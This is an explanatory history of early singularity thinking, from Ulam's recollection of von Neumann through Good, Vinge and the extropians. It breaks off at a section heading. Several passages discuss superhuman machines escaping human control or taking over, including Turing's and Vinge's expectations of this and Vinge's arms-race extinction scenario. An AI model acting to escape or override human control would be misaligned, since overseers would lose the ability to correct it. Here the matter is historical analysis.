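# The singularity and the extropians: early beliefs about a sudden leap in machine intelligence

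## What did "singularity" mean, and where did the idea come from?

The technological singularity is a hypothetical point in history at which machines become smarter than people and the world starts to change too fast, or too strangely, for earlier expectations to be of much use. Believers reasoned that new technology comes from human intelligence, so if people one day built a machine more intelligent than themselves, it could take over the inventing and invent a still more intelligent machine. Many expected a sudden break with all earlier history to follow. Until the 1980s, the believers were a handful of mathematicians, computer scientists and science-fiction writers. In the 1990s, the idea was taken up by the extropians, a libertarian movement that wanted to use technology to overcome ageing and the other limits of human biology.

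The main dates:

- 1958: Stanislaw Ulam, in *John von Neumann 1903-1957*, recalls a conversation about an approaching "essential singularity" in human history.
- 1965: I. J. Good, in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, argues that a machine able to design better machines would set off an "intelligence explosion".
- 1983: Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, calls the event a singularity in a column for the magazine *Omni*.
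- 1988: The roboticist Hans Moravec publishes *Mind Children*, on machines as humanity's descendants. The philosopher Max More begins to set out the extropian philosophy.
- 1993: Vinge makes the case at length for a NASA symposium, in *The Coming Technological Singularity*.
- 1998: The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, argues for superhuman AI within the first third of the next century. The economist Robin Hanson collects criticisms of Vinge's idea for the extropians' online magazine.
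- 2000: Eliezer Yudkowsky and two backers found the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, to bring the event about.
- 2005: The inventor Ray Kurzweil publishes *The Singularity Is Near* and puts the date at 2045.

### Three claims under one word

People have used the word for at least three claims: that change will become very fast, that machines will become smarter than people, and that nobody can predict what the world will be like afterwards. The Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction quotes examples of all three in its entry *Singularity*. In a 1989 story, Marc Stiegler describes the singularity only by its speed, as a time when "the effort to keep up with the change will overwhelm us". Vinge told an interviewer in 2001 that the fundamental thing was creating something smarter than a human. In his 1983 column, he used a comparison to a black hole and emphasized that the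 future would be beyond human understanding. The philosopher David Chalmers, in *The Singularity*, uses the word more narrowly, for a process in which each generation of machines creates a more intelligent one.

Any one of these three claims can be true while the other two are false. Suppose ordinary computers let a drug company double its output of new drugs every year for fifteen years. Medicine changes extremely fast, but no machine is smarter than the company's chemists, and anyone can extrapolate the trend. Suppose instead that the company owns a machine that is better than every living chemist at every kind of thinking, but each drug must still go through ten years of legally required trials. A superhuman mind exists, yet new drugs reach patients at about the old rate and doctors can plan for them. Or suppose the company has neither such a machine nor fast growth, but after thirty years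 of ordinary work it sells a pill that removes the need for sleep. The pill spreads slowly, over two generations, yet nobody could have predicted its effects on wages, marriage or crime.

So evidence for one claim does little to support the others. Computer chips getting cheaper every year is evidence of fast change, but it doesn't show whether anyone will ever write a program that thinks better than a person. The claims can also conflict. Yudkowsky pointed out in 2007 that Kurzweil extends smooth curves past the arrival of superhuman machines, which makes little sense if the future beyond that point is unknowable.

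Such machines are usually called superintelligences. Bostrom defined a superintelligence as an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field", including scientific creativity, wisdom and social skills. By his definition, it could be a digital computer, a network of computers or a mass of cultured brain tissue.

The discontinuity thesis is separate from these beliefs, and much of the later quarrel was about it. It is the claim that machines will go from human-level to far superhuman intelligence in a sudden break from earlier progress. A person can be sure that superintelligence is coming and still expect it to arrive through forty years of steady improvement.

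### Von Neumann's remark

John von Neumann, the Hungarian-American mathematician who did founding work in game theory and computing, died in February 1957. Stanislaw Ulam, a fellow mathematician and his friend of twenty-five years, wrote a long memoir of him for the American Mathematical Society. In its only sentence about the singularity, Ulam recalls a conversation about the ever faster progress of technology and changes in how people live, which seemed to be leading to "some essential singularity in the history of the race". Past that point, human life could not go on in its familiar form.

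To two mathematicians, "essential singularity" had an exact meaning. A singularity is a point where a function stops being well behaved, as 1/x does at x = 0. An essential singularity is more extreme, because however close one stays to the point, the function still comes as near as one likes to every possible value. On the next page of the memoir, Ulam describes how von Neumann used his huge knowledge of history to forecast events by "a sort of analytic continuation". Analytic continuation extends a function from a region where it is known into one where it is not, and it cannot extend a function to an essential singularity. Ulam may well have meant nothing so precise, but if he chose his words with the mathematics in mind, the remark about a singularity concerns the failure of prediction.

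Either way, the remark covers fast change and an unknowable future, but not superhuman minds. In the sentence before it, von Neumann worries that civilization might lose interest in abstract science and turn to "entirely different things", so the talk seems to have been about where human life in general was heading. Vinge wrote in his 1993 essay that von Neumann appeared to be thinking of "normal progress, not the creation of superhuman intellect".

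The evidence for even this much is thin. Ulam puts quotation marks around the remark about science but not around the one about the singularity, so the word could be von Neumann's or part of Ulam's summary. He gives no date for the conversation. Ulam (1957) also told the physicist Robert Oppenheimer in a letter that he had written the first draft of the memoir in haste to meet a deadline. People who call von Neumann the founder of the idea are relying on one sentence of reported speech about something slightly different.

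### Good's argument, premise by premise

Irving John Good gave the claim about superhuman machines its classic form in a 1965 paper. He was a British statistician who had worked with Alan Turing on wartime codebreaking at Bletchley Park, and when the paper was published he held posts at Trinity College, Oxford, and the Atlas Computer Laboratory. He had already presented the argument at IBM in December 1958 and in a 1962 essay, and he traced it back to a book review he wrote in 1951. Stanley Kubrick later consulted him for the film *2001: A Space Odyssey*, according to History of Information's *Irving John Good Originates the Concept of the Technological Singularity*.

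Good starts by defining an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Because of the word "all", a program that plays chess or proves theorems better than any person does not qualify if someone is still better at another kind of thinking.

The next premise, which few would dispute, is that designing machines is one of these intellectual activities. By definition, then, an ultraintelligent machine is far better at designing machines than the best human engineers. If it was the best machine those engineers could build, it ought to be able to design a better one, which would be a better designer still.

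Good concludes from this that there would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion, with human intelligence left far behind, but his premises support only a first improvement and perhaps a second. For an explosion, the improvements have to keep coming without shrinking so fast that their total stays small. If the first redesign added half of the machine's original ability, the next a quarter of it, the next an eighth and so on, the machine would never do better than double where it began. Whether the gains from real redesigns would shrink like this depends on how much harder each further gain is to find, which we can't learn from a definition.

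Good discussed limits to machine intelligence mostly in his earlier essay, *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (1962). He considered whether machines might hit a ceiling below the level of gifted humans, but thought it "odds on" that no such ceiling exists. In a footnote he wondered whether a brain with too many neurons would become impossible to organize, as businesses and countries can be too large, though he preferred other explanations of why humans are not cleverer. One of the volume's editors added in brackets that some problems, such as psychical research, might resist even a very good artificial intelligence for a very long time. Good also considered the worry that a selfish machine would refuse to design its own replacement, and answered that it could improve itself bit by bit, for instance by growing larger.

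The argument ends with the famous line that the first ultraintelligent machine is the last invention people need ever make. Good attached a condition, that the machine must be "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". This condition is strange because the machine itself would supply the instructions for controlling it, and people who needed such instructions would be badly placed to check them. Good (1959) had been blunter in *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata*, the printed version of his IBM lecture. He wrote that the outcome could be a utopia or the extermination of the human race, depending on how the machines handled matters. He thought the important thing would be to "give them the aim of serving human beings", but he did not discuss how to do that.

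Later writers have often dropped the condition that the machine be docile. James Barrat, in a book extract that Gizmodo published, complains that quotations of the passage almost always leave it out. History of Information, for example, ends its quotation at "need ever make". Good also left the condition out of his own conclusions, where he says the ultraintelligent machine is the last invention that man need make, because it leads to an intelligence explosion.

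### From ordinary machines to ultraintelligent ones

The argument so far assumes that an ultraintelligent machine already exists. It leaves open how big a step it is from a machine as clever as an average person to one that far surpasses everybody. Good thought the step was small. B. V. Bowden, a British computing pioneer, had said on television in 1962 that there was no point in building a machine with the intelligence of a man, since it was easier to make human brains by the usual method. Good accepted that a machine of ordinary intelligence would be uneconomical. But if engineers could build one at all, he thought it "fairly probable" that they could build an ultraintelligent one for twice the cost.

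Good put this more colourfully in his 1962 essay, where he said the main problem is to build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. A machine with a baby's intelligence would then cost many times more, and one with the baby Newton's only a small percentage more than that. He reasoned that evolution took billions of years to produce the baby, but only about a million of those were in human form, so the specifically human part should be the easy part.

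In the IBM lecture, Good's argument comes close to the discontinuity thesis. He guessed that no mechanical brain would be really useful until it was near a "critical size", and that the world would therefore pass through "only a very short transition period" between having no really good machines and having large numbers of superb ones. He offered no evidence for this critical size, the weakest part of his account. Although he was the first person to argue for an intelligence explosion, he also wanted a slower approach to it. Unlike most later believers, he thought research on simulating intelligence with ordinary computers was especially valuable because it would lengthen the transition and give people a chance to adapt.

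### Why human survival, and why the brain?

Good's 1965 paper opens with the sentence "The survival of man depends on the early construction of an ultra-intelligent machine." He gives his reasons only in passing, while discussing what such a machine would be worth. He thought it would give the human race a good chance of surviving indefinitely. It would cause social problems, but it might solve those along with the ones that "microbes and men" had already made. On this view, the machine is needed early because the dangers already exist. His 1962 essay suggests that international conflict was among the dangers he had in mind. In it, he imagined an American and a Russian machine holding a summit by satellite and deciding to join up, as a possible route to world government.

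Good was less certain about the benefit than the opening of his paper suggests. An economist had estimated the value to the world of John Maynard Keynes at 100,000 million pounds or more. Good proposed to value an ultraintelligent machine at a million times as much, a "megakeynes", but noted that "the sign is uncertain". He wrote that the human race might become redundant, and asked whether a machine could feel pain and whether people should dismantle it once it was obsolete.

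All this takes up about four pages of a paper of more than fifty, and most of the rest is about the brain. In 1949 the psychologist Donald Hebb had proposed that a thought corresponds to a "cell assembly", a great number of neurons that fire together and act roughly as a unit. Good supposed that an assembly lasts about half a second and keeps the rest of the cortex fairly quiet meanwhile. He added the idea of a subassembly, a smaller and more tightly connected group that typically stays active for about ten seconds after the whole assembly tires and breaks up. Subassemblies would explain how a mind retains what it has just been thinking. They would also explain why one idea calls up another, since two assemblies are associated largely through the subassemblies they share. The meaning of a sentence to a listener would lie in the subassemblies it leaves active.

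Good cared about meaning because he thought it saved space. If a person could express every proposition in a hundred different ways and the brain stored each wording separately, linking two propositions would take 10,000 links between wordings, whereas a brain that stored meanings would need only one. He expected that a machine would also need to save space and would do so in much the same way, so he predicted that the first ultraintelligent machine would be a vast artificial neural network, working in parallel, perhaps with tiny radio transmitters for connections. It would learn language as a child does, through reward and punishment, and nobody would have to solve all the problems of semantics first.

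The explosion argument does not depend on Good's theory of the brain. The argument is about what would follow if an ultraintelligent machine existed, and the theory was his attempt to show that people could build one. His predicted dates were part of this second, more speculative effort, and they became less precise over time. In the IBM lecture, Good guessed that a really useful artificial brain would take twenty years, multiplied or divided by one and a half, assuming it came within a century at all. In 1962 his guess was 1978. In 1965 he said only that an ultraintelligent machine was "more probable than not" within the twentieth century.

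### Turing, Solomonoff, Drexler and Moravec

Turing expected machines to overtake people before Good did. In *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory*, a 1951 talk on the BBC discussion programme *The '51 Society*, he said that once machines had begun to think, they would soon surpass human powers, because they would not die and could sharpen their wits by talking to one another. He said people should expect the machines to take control at some stage, as in *Erewhon*, Samuel Butler's satirical novel of 1872. In another broadcast that year, he called the prospect "remote" but "not astronomically remote", and he thought it would almost certainly come within a thousand years if it came at all. *Mocking AI Panic* quotes the "remote" remark. Turing's reasons did not include Good's loop, in which machines design their successors.

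Ray Solomonoff, an American pioneer of the mathematics of induction, set out a timetable of seven milestones, A to G, in *The time scale of artificial intelligence* (Solomonoff, 1985). Milestone A was the 1956 summer workshop at Dartmouth College that launched AI as a field. Milestone B was a general theory of problem solving, which he thought could take anything from 1 to 50 years. Milestone C was a machine that could usefully work on improving itself, and Milestone D was one that could read almost any English text. Both might follow within five or ten years of the general theory. Milestone E, human-level ability in fields such as mathematics and science, would come a few years after that. About ten years later, there would be enough copies of the machine to match the world's computer scientists (F), and then a machine with many times their capacity (G).

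A feedback loop drives the final stretch. Solomonoff assumed that the cost of computing halves every four years because computer scientists work on it. If adding artificial computer scientists doubled their number, the cost should halve every two years, making the next batch of artificial scientists cheaper and quicker to add. His equations reached infinity at a definite date, about 2036 based on his hardware costs, but he warned that such an infinity usually means the equations have broken down. He settled instead for a hundredfold growth of the scientific community in those last years. That would be like giving humanity a century's discoveries, including relativity, aeroplanes and lasers, in a single year.

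He also knew that attempts to build self-improving programs had achieved little so far. The General Problem Solver, an early AI program by Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, had failed to improve its own methods. Douglas Lenat's program Eurisko had also failed at this, though it did well on several other problems.

Solomonoff shared most of the beliefs of later singularity enthusiasts, including that change would be very fast and that machines would become smarter than people. But he rejected the belief that gave the singularity its name, that the future would become unpredictable. He expected it to become easier to foresee, because very intelligent machines with better models and far more computing power could predict the results of social action much better than anyone had before. He was not certain that people would use the predictions wisely.

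In *Engines of Creation* (1986), the engineer K. Eric Drexler proposed another source of very fast change. He described assemblers, molecule-sized machines that could build almost any object atom by atom, including copies of themselves. Their number could double repeatedly, so a factory could grow as bacteria do. Drexler also expected AI to speed up engineering, but assemblers would transform industry even if no machine ever became smarter than a person. The extropians read him eagerly, and some writers came to use "singularity" for this kind of upheaval as well.

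Moravec, at Carnegie Mellon University, based his argument on hardware. In *Mind Children* he compared the retina's work with the computing power that vision programs need for similar tasks, then scaled up to the whole brain to get roughly ten trillion operations a second. He extended the trend in the price of computing and predicted that a supercomputer would reach that level before 2010. The book also describes uploading, or copying a human mind into a computer, where it could run faster than in a brain. In Moravec's version, a robot surgeon works through the brain layer by layer while the patient stays awake, replacing each layer with a program that behaves the same way. The idea was important to people who hoped to share in the machines' future rather than just watch it.

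Forecasts of this sort rested on Moore's law, named after Intel co-founder Gordon Moore, who observed that the number of components on a chip doubled at regular intervals. By the late 1990s people often stated the law as a doubling of processor speed every eighteen months, and Bostrom used it in that form. The forecasts depend heavily on the rate chosen. A thousandfold improvement takes forty years if cost halves every four years, as Solomonoff assumed, and about fifteen years if speed doubles every eighteen months, and neither estimate covers writing the software.

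### Vinge's column

The event that Solomonoff and Moravec were trying to date already had a name by the time they published these forecasts. Vinge, who taught mathematics at San Diego State University and wrote science fiction, recalled in the 2001 interview that he first spoke of a "technological singularity" on a panel in 1982. He then published a piece of about 900 words in the January 1983 issue of *Omni*. On his web page, *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography*, he later called it "My first in-print fling at the Singularity".

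The Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction reprints the central passage of the column. "We will soon create intelligences greater than our own," Vinge wrote, and when that happens history will have reached a kind of singularity, "as impenetrable as the knotted space-time at the center of a black hole". Unlike von Neumann's phrase, which came from mathematics, this image comes from physics. A black hole is a region from which not even light escapes. At the singularity at its centre, the physicist Stephen Hawking wrote in a passage quoted by the Long Now Foundation, the laws of science and the ability to predict the future would fail.

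Vinge linked two of the three claims by arguing that the future becomes unknowable because something smarter than people is making it. In 2001 he explained that once the creative impetus no longer comes from humans, humans cannot know where it will lead. This argument has some merit, but it supports a weaker conclusion than the black hole analogy implies. For example, a beginner playing chess against a grandmaster can reliably predict the grandmaster will win without being able to predict the moves.

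Vinge came to the problem as a novelist. He wrote that the singularity already "haunts a number of science-fiction writers" because it makes realistic stories about an interstellar future impossible. An author who wanted to set a story more than a century ahead, in a world readers could still understand, would need "a nuclear war in between".

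## What did Vernor Vinge argue in 1993?

Ten years after the *Omni* column, Vinge developed his idea into a full argument in a paper for VISION-21, a symposium that NASA's Lewis Research Center and the Ohio Aerospace Institute held in March 1993. In the abstract, he predicted that within thirty years people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence, and that "shortly after, the human era will be ended." He remains the person most associated with the idea. *Vernor Vinge (1944-2024)*, a 2024 obituary in the science-fiction magazine *Locus*, mentions the singularity before his novels.

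Without its digressions, the essay makes five claims:

1. Technology will soon produce minds more intelligent than any human.
2. Those minds will speed up all progress, including progress in making still better minds.
3. The change will be as great as the appearance of humans among the animals, and perhaps very sudden.
4. Nobody can stop it, because every advance towards it benefits whoever makes it.
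5. People can, at most, influence how it begins.

The runaway in the second claim is Good's intelligence explosion. Vinge quoted Good's passage about it in full, including the condition that the machine be docile, but complained that Good had not pursued the explosion's "most disturbing consequences".

### Four routes and one trend

Vinge listed four ways superhuman intelligence might arise. Engineers might build computers that are "awake" and more intelligent than people. A large computer network might "wake up", with its users, as a single superhuman entity. The link between a person and a computer might become so close that the pair counts as superhuman. Or biologists might find ways to improve the human brain.

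He took this variety as a further reason for confidence, since only one route has to work. This reasoning is sound if the routes can fail independently. If four independent routes each had an even chance of success, at least one would succeed about 94 per cent of the time. But Vinge wrote that computers, networks and interfaces all depended largely on better hardware, and he extended this indirectly to biology in notes from 2003, printed with a later edition (Vinge, 2013, *Technological Singularity*). If every route needs the same trend to continue, and the trend has an even chance of continuing, the overall chance of success can't be above 50 per cent, however many routes there are.

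Vinge based his date largely on the same hardware trend. The writer Charles Platt had pointed out that AI enthusiasts had been promising such things for thirty years. To avoid a deadline that kept moving, Vinge gave specific years, saying he would be surprised if the event came before 2005 or after 2030. He stood by these dates in his 2003 notes and again in a talk to AI researchers (Vinge, 2010).

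The window depended partly on when computers would match the brain's raw power, and Vinge reported disagreement about this at a workshop that the supercomputer company Thinking Machines held in August 1992. Most participants agreed with Moravec that it would take ten to forty years. One minority thought the largest computers were already within a factor of a thousand of the brain's power. Another suspected that single neurons do far more computing than most people assumed, in which case computers might fall short by a factor of ten billion. Even if computing power doubled every eighteen months, closing that gap would take about fifty years, well past 2030.

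The majority's range, 2002 to 2032, is almost the same as Vinge's window, but it covers hardware alone. Vinge expected the software to be "a tricky process, involving lots of false starts". He therefore thought that thinking machines would arrive only when hardware was substantially more powerful than a brain, though his dates left little time for that.

### From natural selection to machine simulation

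Vinge expected a sudden break from steady progress because of an analogy with evolution. Animals adapt mostly through natural selection, which tests every variation on real animals, so "the world acts as its own simulator". Humans can imagine what would happen if they did something, so they can solve many problems thousands of times faster than natural selection can.

Hares evolve thicker fur over generations because those with thin fur freeze. A hunter can imagine wearing a dead hare's skin and be warm by evening. A machine that ran such what-ifs at electronic speed might compare a million coat designs before the hunter started making one. Vinge concluded that the machines would differ from people as radically as people differ from the lower animals, and that developments people had expected in a million years, if ever, would probably come in the next century.

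The analogy is a fair reason to expect faster progress, but a weaker reason to expect a sudden jump. Humans could imagine coats tens of thousands of years before they had steam engines, so their rise was abrupt only by the standards of evolution. Simulations are also limited by the knowledge that goes into them. If nobody knows how a new drug behaves in the liver, running a simulated liver faster won't correct its errors, and someone still has to run the trial.

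Vinge cited only Greg Bear's story "Blood Music" for the idea that the change could happen within hours. He thought the trigger might surprise even the researchers, and imagined one of them protesting, "We were just tweaking some parameters". He admitted that he had "only analogies to point to" for what would happen a day or a month later.

In a 2008 essay quoted in Gizmodo's *Vernor Vinge’s Latest Ideas About the Singularity in IEEE Spectrum*, Vinge pointed to Slammer, a computer worm that swept the internet in 2003, as a sign of how fast software can act on the world. Slammer only copied itself. A superhuman program could do the same once it existed, but the worm is no evidence that a program could become superhuman in an afternoon.

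### Fast minds and better minds

Vinge distinguished two kinds of superhuman mind. "Weak superhumanity" is a mind of human quality that runs much faster than a brain. At a million times human speed, it would do a year of thinking in about half a minute. "Strong superhumanity" is a better kind of mind. Vinge couldn't say precisely what it would be like, so he asked his audience to imagine a dog's mind running at very high speed, and whether "a thousand years of doggy living" would give it any human insight. At a million times normal speed, the dog would live those thousand years in under nine hours, but presumably would still lack human insight. Vinge thought the result might be different if somebody cleverly rewired the dog's mind first.

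The distinction between faster minds and better ones matters for how sudden the change would be. Suppose a chemist's mind ran a million times faster. She could do forty years of thinking about batteries in twenty minutes, but she would then have to wait for a test battery to charge. Other chemists couldn't keep up with all her papers, though they could understand any one of them. A strongly superhuman chemist might need far fewer tests, or might see a way to store energy that no human could follow even when shown the plans. Vinge believed that most speculation about superintelligence was about fast minds, and that the best guesses about the world after the singularity would come from thinking about better ones.

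Most of his evidence, however, is for fast minds. Falling hardware costs are a reason to expect that a machine could run a human-level mind quickly if someone built one, but not that anybody knows how to design a better kind of mind. Fast minds might work out how to build better ones, which would be both fast and strange. On this possibility, Vinge wrote only that there "seems no reason" why progress would not include the creation of still more intelligent beings.

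By 1998 Vinge had become less sure that superhuman beings would be beyond all understanding. Replying to a group of commentators, he said he saw "greater and greater plausibility" in the idea that the self-aware part of a superhuman might be no deeper than a person, but with extraordinarily good intuition because of an enormous amount of unconscious work beneath it.

### Why Vinge thought nobody could prevent it

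Vinge wrote in 1993 that "if the technological Singularity can happen, it will". He argued that even if every government understood the threat and was "in deadly fear of it", the work would continue, because each advance in automation brings an economic, military or even artistic advantage. Banning such advances "merely assures that someone else will get them first".

Vinge's argument is strongest when the steps are small, because then nobody has to decide to build a superhuman mind. A bank automates its loan approvals because a rival has done so, an air force buys a better guidance system for the same reason, and the sales pay for the next generation of machines. A government that wanted to stop the process would have to forbid something useful at every stage. But Vinge gave no example of a technology that governments had tried and failed to hold back, and he assumed without argument that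 rivals could not agree on limits and check that they were kept.

He also doubted that people could contain a superhuman machine once they had built it, but he thought they could still choose the starting conditions. He wrote that even the largest avalanche begins with something small, though it may not be clear which nudge is the right one.

### Extinction, and possibly worse

Vinge warned in the essay that the time after the singularity could be "pretty bad", so his reputation as an enthusiast is only partly deserved. He named human extinction as one possibility and thought it might not be the most frightening.

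Vinge reasoned from the way people treat animals. He argued that a superhuman machine would not be humanity's tool, "any more than humans are the tools of rabbits or robins or chimpanzees". A world of superhuman minds would still have plenty of work for minds of about human ability, so it might use them as components. Some might only process signals, while others might be very humanlike but with a single-minded dedication "that would put them in a mental hospital in our era". He thought these creatures might be the closest thing left to human beings.

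Vinge found a little comfort in a rule that he remembered as Good's, though he could never trace the source: treat your inferiors as you would like your superiors to treat you. He admitted that most of his friends didn't believe in it, because it is so hard to say what the superior party gains.

Even the best outcome, in which people became superhuman themselves and lived for as long as they liked, troubled Vinge. A mind that never grew would, after a few thousand years, be "more like a repeating tape loop than a person", while one that did grow might end up with no fellow-feeling for the person it had once been. Strong superhumans might also copy and merge parts of themselves, and there might then be no good answer to who had survived. Vinge said he would be more comfortable looking at all this from a thousand years away "instead of twenty".

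Vinge also distrusted his own hopes. In 1998 Yudkowsky argued that the singularity was both good and close to inevitable. Vinge replied that he wanted to say "Yes, yes!", but noticed that many of the most successful ideologies, true or not, had gained their strength from the same pair of claims. He also suspected that he had come to the subject hoping that logic and technology would lead to conclusions that met some inner need.

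### Could people keep up by improving themselves?

Vinge had hoped to find a safer path in what he called intelligence amplification, the use of computers to make people cleverer. He had written fiction about it since the 1960s; the hero of his story "Bookworm, Run!" is a chimpanzee that experimenters have raised to human intelligence. In the essay he wrote that amplification was very likely a much easier route than pure AI, since in humans "the hardest development problems have already been solved". He thought a person with a PhD and a good workstation could probably already get full marks on any written intelligence test.

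Many of his proposals were modest. He wanted chess tournaments to admit teams of a human and a computer, artists to work with machines as partners, and engineers to let people use computers away from a desk. He also wanted office networks that made a group more capable than its members, though he warned that in politics such a system would enforce the power of whoever wrote the rules. He thought the internet was advancing fastest of all and might bring on the singularity "before anything else".

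Vinge thought direct links to the brain were further off. Even 100 bits a second would greatly help stroke patients. A connection through the optic nerve might carry about a million bits a second, but surgeons would have to place a vast number of electrodes very precisely. Adding a new channel alongside the existing senses would be harder still, so he suggested experiments on animal embryos, whose brains could grow around the connection.

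None of this reassured Vinge about safety. One early reader pointed out that amplifying individuals would create "a rather sinister elite". Humans also carry instincts from millions of years of deadly competition, so a machine designed from scratch might be kinder. He was sure only that the proposals deserved consideration and might give people more options.

He still preferred this route twelve years later. In *Talk for Accelerating Change 2005*, Vinge (2005) argued that amplified researchers might be able to keep up as the runaway approached. They might not slow it down, but they could allow some thoughtful control. He wanted public research encouraged because nobody could ban secret military research. He also repeated a warning from his friend Mike Gannis, who said that if people were going to turn themselves into gods, he would trust only himself to go first.

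### Signs that it is not coming

Vinge also described what people should expect to see if he was wrong. In 1993 he was thinking mainly of hardware. If neurons were far more powerful than most people assumed, or if the physicist Roger Penrose and the philosopher John Searle were right to attack the idea of thinking machines, hardware improvements would begin to level off in the early 2000s. Chips would become too complex for people to improve further, and no machine could take over the design work. People would own wonderful gadgets, but no machine would ever wake up. It would probably look like a golden age, and it would also be "an end of progress", much as the biologist Gunther Stent had predicted in 1969.

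Vinge argued that if the singularity was coming, machines would take over higher and higher levels of work until technological unemployment finally became real. Radical ideas would also become commonplace ever faster. He said that when he began writing, a new idea took decades to reach the wider culture, but now it seemed to take about eighteen months. He acknowledged that "this could just be me losing my imagination as I get old".

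In his 2003 notes, Vinge said that he had missed the strongest argument against the singularity. People might have all the computing power they needed and still be unable to organize it into a superhuman mind. He gave this worry the form of a half-joking law, Murphy's Counterpoint to Moore's Law, which says that the greatest possible effectiveness of software grows with the logarithm of the power of the hardware:

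E = k log₁₀ H

Here E is the effectiveness of the software, H is the power of the hardware and k is a constant. Every tenfold improvement in hardware adds k to the software's effectiveness. If hardware power doubles every eighteen months, its logarithm rises in a straight line, so exponential progress in hardware gives only slow, steady progress in software. When Vinge proposed the law in 1998, he called it "a bungle" because he had no way of measuring effectiveness, and he did not claim that it was true.

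Vinge's formula was vague, but he proposed a specific symptom. If programmers kept building large systems as engineering projects, trying to determine everything in advance, he would bet on Murphy's Counterpoint. If developers of very powerful systems turned to biological methods and accepted some of the unpredictability of animals, the singularity was probably coming. In that case, he wrote, the most powerful systems in ten or fifteen years might be best described in animal, or at least biological, terms.

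### The ranking of September 1998

Vinge wrote these replies for a debate that Hanson organized. Hanson explains in *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept* that he invited 34 people to comment on the idea and 13 did. Vinge answered them, and the debate moved to the extropians' email list for two weeks. Hanson and More doubted that the change would be so sudden, and Bostrom doubted that it would be so unpredictable.

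Under this pressure, Vinge reduced his position to two claims. He argued that superhuman intelligence was plausible if technical progress continued for "another few years", and that progress after that would be harder to understand than any in the past. He treated everything else as scenarios, which he sorted into no singularity (or none that anyone could recognize), a hard takeoff and a soft takeoff. In his 2003 notes, he estimated that a hard takeoff would take a few hundred hours and a soft one would take decades, perhaps more than a century.

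He also ranked the scenarios by likelihood, while calling it "really foolish" to bet and dating his opinion to the second, at 10:58:51 on the morning of 15 September:

1. A very hard takeoff from a system spread over a great many small, networked processors.
2. No singularity, because people never get beyond software engineering and fail to manage complexity.
3. Intelligence amplification, tied with "Metaman", the writer Gregory Stock's name for humanity and its machines as a single superorganism. Vinge expected Metaman to be a very gentle takeoff.

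He ranked the scenarios but gave no probabilities, so he may have thought even the top one was less than 50% likely. He had not listed that scenario in 1993. He did not name a conventional AI project in the ranking, though elsewhere in the message he said that AI had a high possibility of a hard takeoff.

Vinge put a hard takeoff first, but he told More that a slow one would be "ever so much safer" and that he hoped for it. He most feared a hard takeoff during an arms race between two countries, each believing that the first to reach superintelligence would win for good. They would spy on each other with better and better machines, until both took very big risks in the last few hours of the race. Vinge wrote that this "might be a real extinction event."

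### The talks of 2005 and 2007

In *Talk for USENIX'05*, given in April 2005 to an association of computing professionals, Vinge (2005) advised the audience not to trust any extrapolation of a trend, "however sophisticated", or any "single grand projection". This was good advice, although he had not entirely followed it in 1993.

Vinge offered four scenarios. A disaster might knock out the semiconductors that nearly everything depends on. Hardware might level off, leaving programmers to pick through old code forever. Governments might use computers to enforce the law everywhere. Or the singularity might come, which he called "a little extreme" but still the most likely outcome short of disaster. That leaves open how likely he thought disaster was. Someone who gave disaster 60 per cent, the singularity 25 and all other outcomes together 15 could have said the same. That September he called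 the singularity "not at all a sure thing".

In February 2007, Vinge gave a talk on futures without a singularity to the Long Now Foundation, which promotes long-term thinking. *What If the Singularity Does NOT Happen* (Vinge, 2007) described an "Age of Failed Dreams" that begins with software. Ambitious projects fail so badly that no amount of money can hide it, and a bug in an automatic air-traffic system sends a dozen aircraft to the same point in the sky. Customers then stop paying for faster chips that nobody can use properly, manufacturers slow down, and Moore's law fails without reaching a physical limit. In Vinge's scenario, ageing nerds in 2040 wander their retirement homes asking, "where's the Singularity?"

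The world might then return to the nuclear stand-off of the Cold War, enter a long golden age with a smaller and richer population, or go through an endless cycle of collapse and recovery. Vinge found the cycle much more plausible than the golden age, and urged people to build self-sufficient settlements in space so that one catastrophe could not kill everyone.

Vinge had long likened the singularity to the rise of humans, but in 2010 he switched to the Cambrian explosion, when a great variety of complex animals appeared about half a billion years ago. Several of his routes might succeed at once and fill the world with many kinds of mind. He thought these minds should be glad to have ordinary humans around as "the all-purpose backup" in case of disaster.

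## Why did the extropians trust technological progress?

Although much of what Vinge predicted frightened him, the extropians mostly looked forward to it. They believed that technology would keep making life longer, richer and freer, and that people who acted on this belief would help make it true.

The extropians took their name from "extropy", a word Tom Bell coined in 1988 as the opposite of entropy, the physicist's measure of disorder. Bell was a student at the University of Southern California and wrote as T. O. Morrow. His fellow student Max More defined extropy as a measure of intelligence, energy, diversity, growth and several other good qualities. Nobody could measure it, and *Principles of Extropy* (More, 2003) explains that he meant it only as a metaphor for whatever helps people flourish.

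### The people and the numbers

Max More grew up in Bristol, England, as Max O'Connor, and disliked the gloom of the 1970s, when "everyone thought the world was going to end". The newspaper profile *Up, up and away* (McClellan, 1995) reports that he was the first person in Europe to sign up with Alcor, an American cryonics company that freezes people after death in the hope that later medicine can revive them.

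In autumn 1988 More and Morrow published the first issue of a magazine, *Extropy*, with a print run of fifty copies according to *The Subculture*. Their Extropy Institute dates from 1990, by its own account. Its email list followed in 1991, and it held five conferences between 1994 and 2001. In *Extropy Institute information*, More (1997) told new members that Marvin Minsky, a founder of AI research, gave the main speech at the second conference.

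The movement was small. McClellan counted about 360 paid members in early 1995 and another 500 on the email list, and More admitted that the institute was scraping by. *The Extropian Creed* reports that the magazine had "several thousand subscribers" before it moved to the web in 1997. Both figures could be right, since people could read the magazine without joining, but McClellan, who interviewed More at his office, is the safer guide to the institute's size.

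Its members' later work made it more influential than one would expect from these numbers. Hanson, Bostrom and Yudkowsky argued on the list. So did Anders Sandberg, a Swedish neuroscientist who later worked with Bostrom at Oxford, and Hal Finney, Nick Szabo and Wei Dai, three programmers interested in electronic money. People have suspected each of these three programmers of being Bitcoin's unknown inventor. *Wired* profiled the group in October 1994.

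### Five principles

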